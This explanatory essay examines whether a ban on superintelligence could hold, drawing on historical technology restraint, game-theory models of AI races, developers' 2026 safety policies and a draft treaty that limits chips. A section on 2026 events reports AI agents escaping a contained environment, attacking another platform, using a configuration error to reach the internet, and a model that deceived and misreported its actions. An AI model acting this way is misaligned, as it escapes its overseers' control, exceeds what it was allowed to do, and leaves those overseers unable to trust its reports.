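| Biological weapons | Doubtful, as germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side | Many states and some small groups | Low, because vaccine research uses similar equipment | Treaty in force since 1975; the Soviet Union broke it for well over a decade |
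| Recombinant DNA | Large, both scientific and commercial | A growing number of ordinary laboratories | Low during the work, high on publication | A short pause from 1974, then safety rules that regulators relaxed |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Specialised laboratories | Low before a birth | About thirty years since the first cloned sheep, with no confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Small at first, perhaps large over generations | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | Broken in China in 2018; still rare |
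| Mirror bacteria | Unclear | Nobody yet | Moderate, since the work would take specialists years | Less than two years since a prominent warning |

Nuclear weapons fit Vinge's argument best. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. The United States then built the bomb as fast as it could. Bostrom writes that many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Spies helped, but Bostrom thinks the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

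Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons worked much better than preventing their invention. Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states in 2019, and most of the thirty or so states that started or considered a weapons programme gave it up. He gives treaties part of the credit, but he also thinks the world was lucky that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. In that case, even if the United States had banned nuclear physics, students shut out of the field would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have discovered the secret.

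Biological weapons show how a ban can fail when the work is easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and didn't return to them. As Vinge predicted, one side stopped and the other got the weapons. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from cheating.

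In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, scientists agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. The field was still small, and its members depended on a few public funders. By the early 1980s, companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to wait for safety rules, but nobody there was trying to give up the technology.

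Grace finds human genetic manipulation a more impressive example of restraint. Countries barely pursue it, she writes, although it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. However, the temptation for politicians is weak, because a government would have to wait about twenty years for an edited child to grow up and would need a great many such children to gain any national advantage. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a court later sent him to prison. One person was enough to break the norm, but the harm didn't spread beyond the children.

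Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules that make up ordinary life. In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had worked towards making them, warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms and urged researchers not to create them. They thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away. Researchers rarely object so early, but they are giving up little, because they can still study mirror-image molecules without making a living cell. It is not yet clear whether they would still hold back if the last steps became easy.

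None of these technologies combined a very large advantage, many capable builders, and work that was easy to hide. The bomb was the most tempting, and scarce materials accounted for much of the restraint. Cloning has the longest unbroken record of restraint, but there was little to gain from it. Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and they are a biased sample. People forget technologies that nobody built, so restraint may be more common than it looks, but the examples that come to mind may be those in which it required little sacrifice.

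### Larger temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others or because of ethical concerns. It excludes cases in which people avoided a technology simply because it was useless or dangerous to them.

AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases, including geoengineering and nuclear power. Geoengineering would deliberately cool the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at only $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented the research needed to find out whether it is safe. Italy banned nuclear power completely,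 while American safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries that resisted nuclear power lost $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year by doing so.

The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for the disease until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

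AI Impacts suggests several reasons why restraint held. A company that broke the rules would have paid fines and lost its reputation. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Restricting use also slows development, because manufacturers normally cut costs as they build more. The nuclear industry built fewer plants after about 1970, so it had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

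An individual scientist can have surprising influence while a field is small. A strong taboo delayed research on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

Developers in all three cases would not have captured the full value of what they created, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to question whether the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine maker doesn't earn the value of every life it saves, and cleaner air from nuclear power benefits people who never pay the power company. AI Impacts expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create than nuclear power companies could. One reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argued in a comment that politicians will find it harder to build support for strict rules on AI than they did with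 nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later.

AI Impacts also points out that a nuclear plant is easy to recognise under construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Restraint may also have to work better for AI than it has for nuclear power, because a single AI system might endanger everyone, while two badly run power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one.

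### Whether superintelligence is a prize

A defender of Vinge can reply that even a trillion dollars a year is a poor comparison, because a superintelligence could design weapons, run companies and invent other technologies. Its owner might gain an advantage in every field at once, and no one has ever turned down such an advantage.

But the reply assumes that whoever builds the machine will control it. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. A superintelligence that escapes its builder's control gives the builder no advantage, and may kill the builder along with everyone else. In her earlier essay, Grace calls the extreme version of such a race a "suicide race", in which everyone loses everything as soon as anyone builds the machine. In that situation, a rival's project is no reason to start your own.

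But Vinge believed that nobody could control such a machine. If he was right, his premise that every advance benefits its owner fails for the most important advance, the machine itself.

Grace thinks this could make restraint much easier than people suppose. She points out that almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would do them no good. If superintelligence were as clearly bad for its builder, spreading good information might achieve much of what a ban would.

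Developers disagree about the danger, and each acts on its own judgment. If twenty developers could build a superintelligent machine and nineteen thought it suicidal, the twentieth might still go ahead. The larger the group, the more optimistic its most optimistic member is likely to be. Developers also don't know in advance at what level of capability they will lose control. Each system up to that level may be obedient and profitable, so competition can lead them up to it without anyone intending to cross it.

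Vinge's argument therefore still holds, but it depends more on error than he suggested. Someone has to build the machine because they overestimate their control over it, or because they prefer a small chance of winning to none. Convincing evidence of danger would reduce the temptation to build it. That was never possible with the atomic bomb, because the bomb plainly did what its makers wanted.

### "Eventually" and "soon"

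People often argue that because a ban can't last forever, it isn't worth having. Grace describes this as treating any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all. A simple calculation shows how different the two claims are.

If a ban has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is 0.99^*n*, or 37% for a century. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having failed, is ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.99, or 69 years. The table shows how much these figures depend on the yearly risk.

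| Yearly chance of failure | Half-life | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 69 years | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 14 years | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 7 years | 12% | 0.003% |

Every ban in the table eventually fails, so Vinge would be right about all of them. But whether a ban lasts seven years or seven centuries matters to anyone alive today, and his argument gives no reason to expect one over the other. The 1% figure is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true rate for a ban on superintelligence, and the Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect.

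The risk that a ban fails depends heavily on the number of possible builders. If each of ten builders independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the ban in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 1%. With a hundred builders it is 9.5%, and with a thousand it is 63%, so the ban would probably fail in its first year. A ban that works while only a few companies can afford the computing power could fail once better software lets many others do the same work.

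Some critics of a long ban on AGI fear that it will one day run on a personal computer, and that only a global police state could then stop people from building it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that such fears haven't come true for other restricted technologies. This is somewhat reassuring, but home computers have improved much faster than the ability of home laboratories to enrich uranium.

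The yearly risk could also change. If it starts at 1% and doubles every ten years, the ban's half-life falls from 69 years to about 26. If it starts at 1% and halves every fifty years, because inspectors get better or governments come to trust each other, the ban has about a 48% chance of never failing. So a ban that carries some risk every year need not eventually fail if that risk shrinks quickly enough. This is why Vinge needs to show that no authority could ever bind everyone, but he doesn't, and the historical cases aren't enough to settle the question.

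His argument is much stronger as a warning about bans if the world stays roughly as it is now, with many capable builders, weak enforcement and a valuable technology that at least some builders believe they can control. Even then, "someone else will build it" gives a particular developer a reason to build first only if doing so leads to a better result than waiting. Bostrom notes that the date of an invention can matter even when the invention is certain.

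## Why developers race and when they would stop

Vinge said that competition would drive people to build superhuman intelligence, but he didn't work out how. Later writers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why developers might take risks they would all rather avoid, and when they would stop.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

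A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. If µ is small, the teams are so alike that a weaker one can easily get ahead by skimping on safety.

The race is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can let the leader win, for an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*), or overtake by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so a leader who wants to stay ahead has to keep its safety at or below that level. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls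 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice, for three states of knowledge. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
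|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the importance of skill set at µ = 5 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

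Surprisingly, more information can increase the danger. Take two teams with full enmity and µ = 2. If neither knows who is ahead, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. But it also makes the AI more dangerous in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to cut safety. Once they learn that they are close, the gain is larger, so they cut it.

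Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but which of the other two cases is riskier depends on the parameters. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

The model makes two large simplifications. The teams choose only once, so they can't watch each other and respond. At full enmity, a disaster is also no worse for a team than losing the race, which is hard to believe if the disaster might kill everyone.

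### When caution becomes the better choice

We can vary the danger in a smaller example, where two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they go at the same speed, they share the prize equally. If only one goes fast, it wins the whole prize. A winner that goes fast causes a disaster with probability *p*, in which case each developer loses 100 and there is no prize. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

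| Developer | Rival | Payoff | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Cautious | 100 − 200*p* | 80 | 20 |
| Cautious | Cautious | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 − 150*p* | 35 | −10 |
| Cautious | Fast | −100*p* | −10 | −40 |

At *p* = 0.1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 35 each, although they would get 50 each if both were cautious. Even if one developer sincerely promises to be cautious, the other still has a reason to cheat.

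At *p* = 0.4, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A developer whose rival is cautious gets 50 by being cautious too and only 20 by going fast, so neither wants to break a mutual slowdown. The game changes at *p* = 0.25, where going fast alone also gets 50.

A developer in the stag hunt still has to trust its rival, because caution is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also be cautious is above (1 − *p*)/(3*p*). This threshold is 78% when *p* = 0.3, 50% when *p* = 0.4 and 22% when *p* = 0.6. An agreement is much easier to keep in this situation, since inspectors only have to reassure developers who already want to comply.

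But mutual racing also remains stable, however costly the disaster. If its rival is going fast, a developer gains 50(1 − *p*) by going fast too, and the cost of the disaster doesn't affect its choice because it would bear that cost either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to AGI and concludes that developers will race however large the catastrophe is.

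That conclusion is too strong if the rival would hold back. A developer that goes fast against a cautious rival creates the danger itself, so the size of the loss affects its choice. If a disaster means a loss of *D* instead of 100, the game becomes a stag hunt once *p* exceeds 50/(100 + *D*). When the loss is ten times the size of the prize, that threshold is only 4.5%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related objection to the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a rival starts its project in response to a state's own, that state can't treat the rival's speed as fixed.

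Danger can also change developers' incentives when it falls only on the developer who takes the risk. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development yields more in every round, but the risk of disaster accumulates. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would therefore do better by being safe if the accumulated risk exceeds about 13%.

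### When developers disagree about the danger

If both developers come to believe that haste is dangerous enough, their prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, even if the prize and the law stay the same. But if they disagree about the danger, the less worried developer can determine what both do. Suppose one developer puts *p* at 0.4 and the other at 0.1. The second will go fast whatever the first does. The first knows this, so it compares a payoff of −40 for caution with −10 for speed and goes fast too.

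Developers who agree on *p* may still race if they don't know that they agree. Two developers who both put *p* at 0.4 will still race if each thinks it more likely than not that the other puts it at 0.1. A public test that both watched would therefore do more good than a private warning to each.

However, developers don't have to agree on the probability of disaster. One could put it at 35% and the other at 90%, and both would prefer a mutual slowdown. Disagreement prevents a slowdown only if a developer's estimate is below the level at which they would prefer one, and that level depends on how bad they think the disaster would be.

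*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers in a large survey put the chance of a similarly severe disaster at 10% or more. A developer who accepted the 5% figure would race if it thought a disaster as bad as the prize was good, but would prefer a mutual slowdown if it thought the disaster twenty times as bad. The argument is therefore partly about values, so better measurements of risk won't settle all of it. Readers can enter their own estimates using the sliders in the online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*.

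### Leads and larger fields

Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that if a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure how capability translates into victory. It shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before pausing is better for a state than racing. The lead in the lower rows is slightly larger than the advantage a state gets from racing.

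| State | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead | Always better to pause | 1.4 |
| Behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states race if they rate a catastrophe at 1. If they rate it at 5, each would pause if it expected the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. When one state leads and both rate a catastrophe at 2, the leader pauses even if its rival races, but the state behind races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this scenario "Subversion". If one state leads and both rate a catastrophe at 5, both pause.

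A large lead therefore makes restraint less risky for the leader, but does not guarantee that anyone else will hold back. The experiment on falling behind likewise found that players who lost ground developed less safely.

Roussel and colleagues believe that states increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, polls and government action in 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI and a declaration on AI risks by 28 countries. This evidence is weak because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and public worry doesn't show that governments fear a catastrophe more than they want supremacy. Two of the researchers also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. Roussel and colleagues leave the effect of differing beliefs to future work.

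For companies, the number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which agrees with the usual result in *Racing to the Precipice*. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments by firms can help in some circumstances.

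### Watching a rival over time

Developers make many decisions during a race, so they can reward or punish what their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. In their model, safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

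Suppose that a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances at half that speed. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is constant while the leading firm is ahead of safety. If both firms slow to the safe pace, each gives up half of its 10% net gain, or 5% a year, so they race if the risk is below 5%. A firm that slows while its rival never does gives up half of 20%, or 10% a year. If the risk is between 5% and 10%, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 10%, mutual restraint is still stable but perpetual racing is not.

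This differs from the preemption argument because slowing down makes a firm somewhat safer even when its rival keeps racing. While the leader waits, nobody is ahead of the safe level until the rival catches up. A leader may then slow down alone if the danger is greater. If the rival is already ahead of the safe level, though, waiting won't remove the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. They find that slowdowns are harder to sustain when firms can hide a model until they deploy it, because a firm that breaks a slowdown can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the example above, if firms discount future profits at 15% a year and the risk is 7%, they can sustain a slowdown as long as the delay between building a model and revealing it is no more than 4.7 years. If the risk is 5.1%, the limit is only about ten weeks.

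In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can respond only by adjusting their own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model instead lets firms see whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. An inspector who confirmed that a company had stopped training, without publishing how capable its models were, might avoid much of the danger in the first model while still giving rivals the information that deters cheating in the second.

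### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the policy used to commit the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

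Anthropic's reasoning closely matches the bottom row of the two-developer table. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but only the winner's precautions affect the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* as well.

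According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to match competitors' measures if they were more effective and no more expensive. It also turned some demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

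In a stag hunt, a conditional promise is reasonable because it protects a developer whose rivals race. An unconditional promise gives rivals more assurance, but breaking it can damage trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes outsiders who concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. If rivals agree, they will need more evidence before they believe the next promise.

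OpenAI, by contrast, stopped some work on its own. In July its agents broke out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in August that the company had put a two-week pause on training meant to prepare its latest models for release. In September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had used AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

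OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its actions and went beyond its authorised tasks.

OpenAI's rivals didn't wait for it. 9to5Mac reported the release of Grok 4.6 by Elon Musk's AI company on 12 August. Reuters reported Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both during OpenAI's second pause.

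These events disprove the simplest claim about races, that no developer will ever stop while others continue. They are much weaker evidence on whether a developer would stop for long to protect everyone else. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI could expect to be held responsible, so it bore much of the risk itself. A model that hides what it has done is also a poor product. And OpenAI still had other models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

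The pauses were also short, lasting about 25 days in total, and the first covered only some training. OpenAI was evidently willing to lose that much time, but a six-month pause would be a very different decision. Major developers were announcing new models within weeks of each other, so few could count on a six-month lead. Anthropic's condition of a significant lead may therefore be hardest to meet when the race is close and the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest.

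Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will too. Investors add to the pressure. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for a slower pace in September, and AI stocks fell that week.

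## Banning superintelligence by international agreement

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early call for giving up dangerous technologies. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired published in April 2000, he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He expected small groups to be able to misuse these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large state projects. He proposed *relinquishment*, by which he meant that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

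The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that abandoning whole fields of technology would take a police state, drive the work underground and deny treatments to people with cancer. But he supported narrow relinquishment, which doesn't need such a state. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build machines that copy themselves in the natural environment.

A ban on superintelligence could fall on either side of Kurzweil's line, depending on what it takes to enforce it. If anyone could build superintelligence on a laptop, governments would have to watch every laptop. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on AGI would fail because AI research has many innocent uses and is easy to hide. Since then, frontier developers have come to depend on huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than programs.

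### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for a ban relies on those chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training a model whether it will have that ability, so the draft also bans activities that lead towards superintelligence.

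The United States and China would lead the agreement, since most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that nearly every state join, with sanctions against some that refuse.

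The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members. Each member would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve training and classify research. Its director-general could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its status is in dispute. It could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

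The table gives the draft's main limits. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
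| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together or on a fast network | More computing power or memory than 16 H100s | Owners must keep the chips in a registered, monitored facility |

The ceiling on training is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models. The Technical Body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

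A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The Technical Body could demand copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

### Why the draft controls chips

A simple calculation shows why sixteen chips are a workable limit. A chip like the H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, sixteen chips provide:

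16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year

The largest cluster that could stay unregistered, sixteen chips, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would take about seven hours. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the sixteen chips, because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. Under either estimate, breaking the limit quickly would take many more chips.

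Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site of that size and could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory onward. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but building one in secret would be very hard.

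Existing chips are more of a problem. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, using sales records, electricity data, satellite images and interviews with technicians. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. They could measure power use, install cameras and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with current methods moves far more data between chips than running a model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace many of the inspectors,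 but Scher and colleagues think the devices could take two to five years to develop.

### How better algorithms erode the limits

A limit on compute restrains AI only if the compute needed for a given level of ability stays roughly constant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins, using the chip speeds from the five-year calculation.

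| Years since the agreement began | Compute needed for the same ability | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 weeks |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 2½ days |

To keep up, governments would have to cut the sixteen-chip limit to a third of its previous level each year, reaching a single chip after about two and a half years. They would then have to start monitoring ordinary computers, which would turn a narrow relinquishment into the broad kind that Kurzweil warned about. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

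The draft would therefore restrict research as well as training. The research restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still develop specialised systems, such as tools for medical diagnosis. An alternative is to cap researchers' compute without restricting what they study.

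How long the ban can last depends heavily on how well it limits progress in algorithms. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small models, governments would reach the one-chip limit in almost seven years. If algorithms improved 10% a year, they would reach it in 29 years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades, so the ban would have to stop nearly all progress in algorithms.

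A sudden advance in algorithms could also weaken the agreement's limits on compute. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The Technical Body would test newly trained models and could lower the limits if their abilities were creeping up. But this would work much better against gradual progress than against another invention like the transformer.

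Verifying limits on research means monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, perhaps only hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum and be exempt from confidentiality agreements. Monitoring everyone with relevant knowledge would be harder, because about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions know the basics.

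AI systems may also do the research themselves. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing systems didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that if this changed, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic says AI has since taken over a growing share of its research, so an agreement signed now might need those controls from the start.

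### Enforcing, leaving and lifting the ban

A state that suspects a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved the request, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Each could apparently also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft's formal procedures are therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

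Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well, and the draft agreement forbids either from interfering with the other's satellites. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any party could sabotage or seize a dangerous project's equipment or, as a last resort, destroy it by military force. These measures could be used even against a country that had never signed.

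A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers can fail. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. As a stronger measure, they suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips.

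The agreement has no end date, but its purpose is to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when four conditions hold:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
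- A single, globally monitored project is ready to proceed with due caution.

The treaty's articles don't include the conditions for lifting the ban, and the details of those conditions remain open. To lift the ban, the Council would have to amend the agreement by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep it in place even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

### The case for a ban

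In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case for a halt. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods even remotely like today's, humans will go extinct.

Scher and colleagues give similar reasons for thinking alignment is hard. Developers train an AI instead of programming its goals, so nobody can reliably tell what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. It might behave well in training and pursue something else once it has more power. Developers can notice this mistake in a weak system and try again, but they may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

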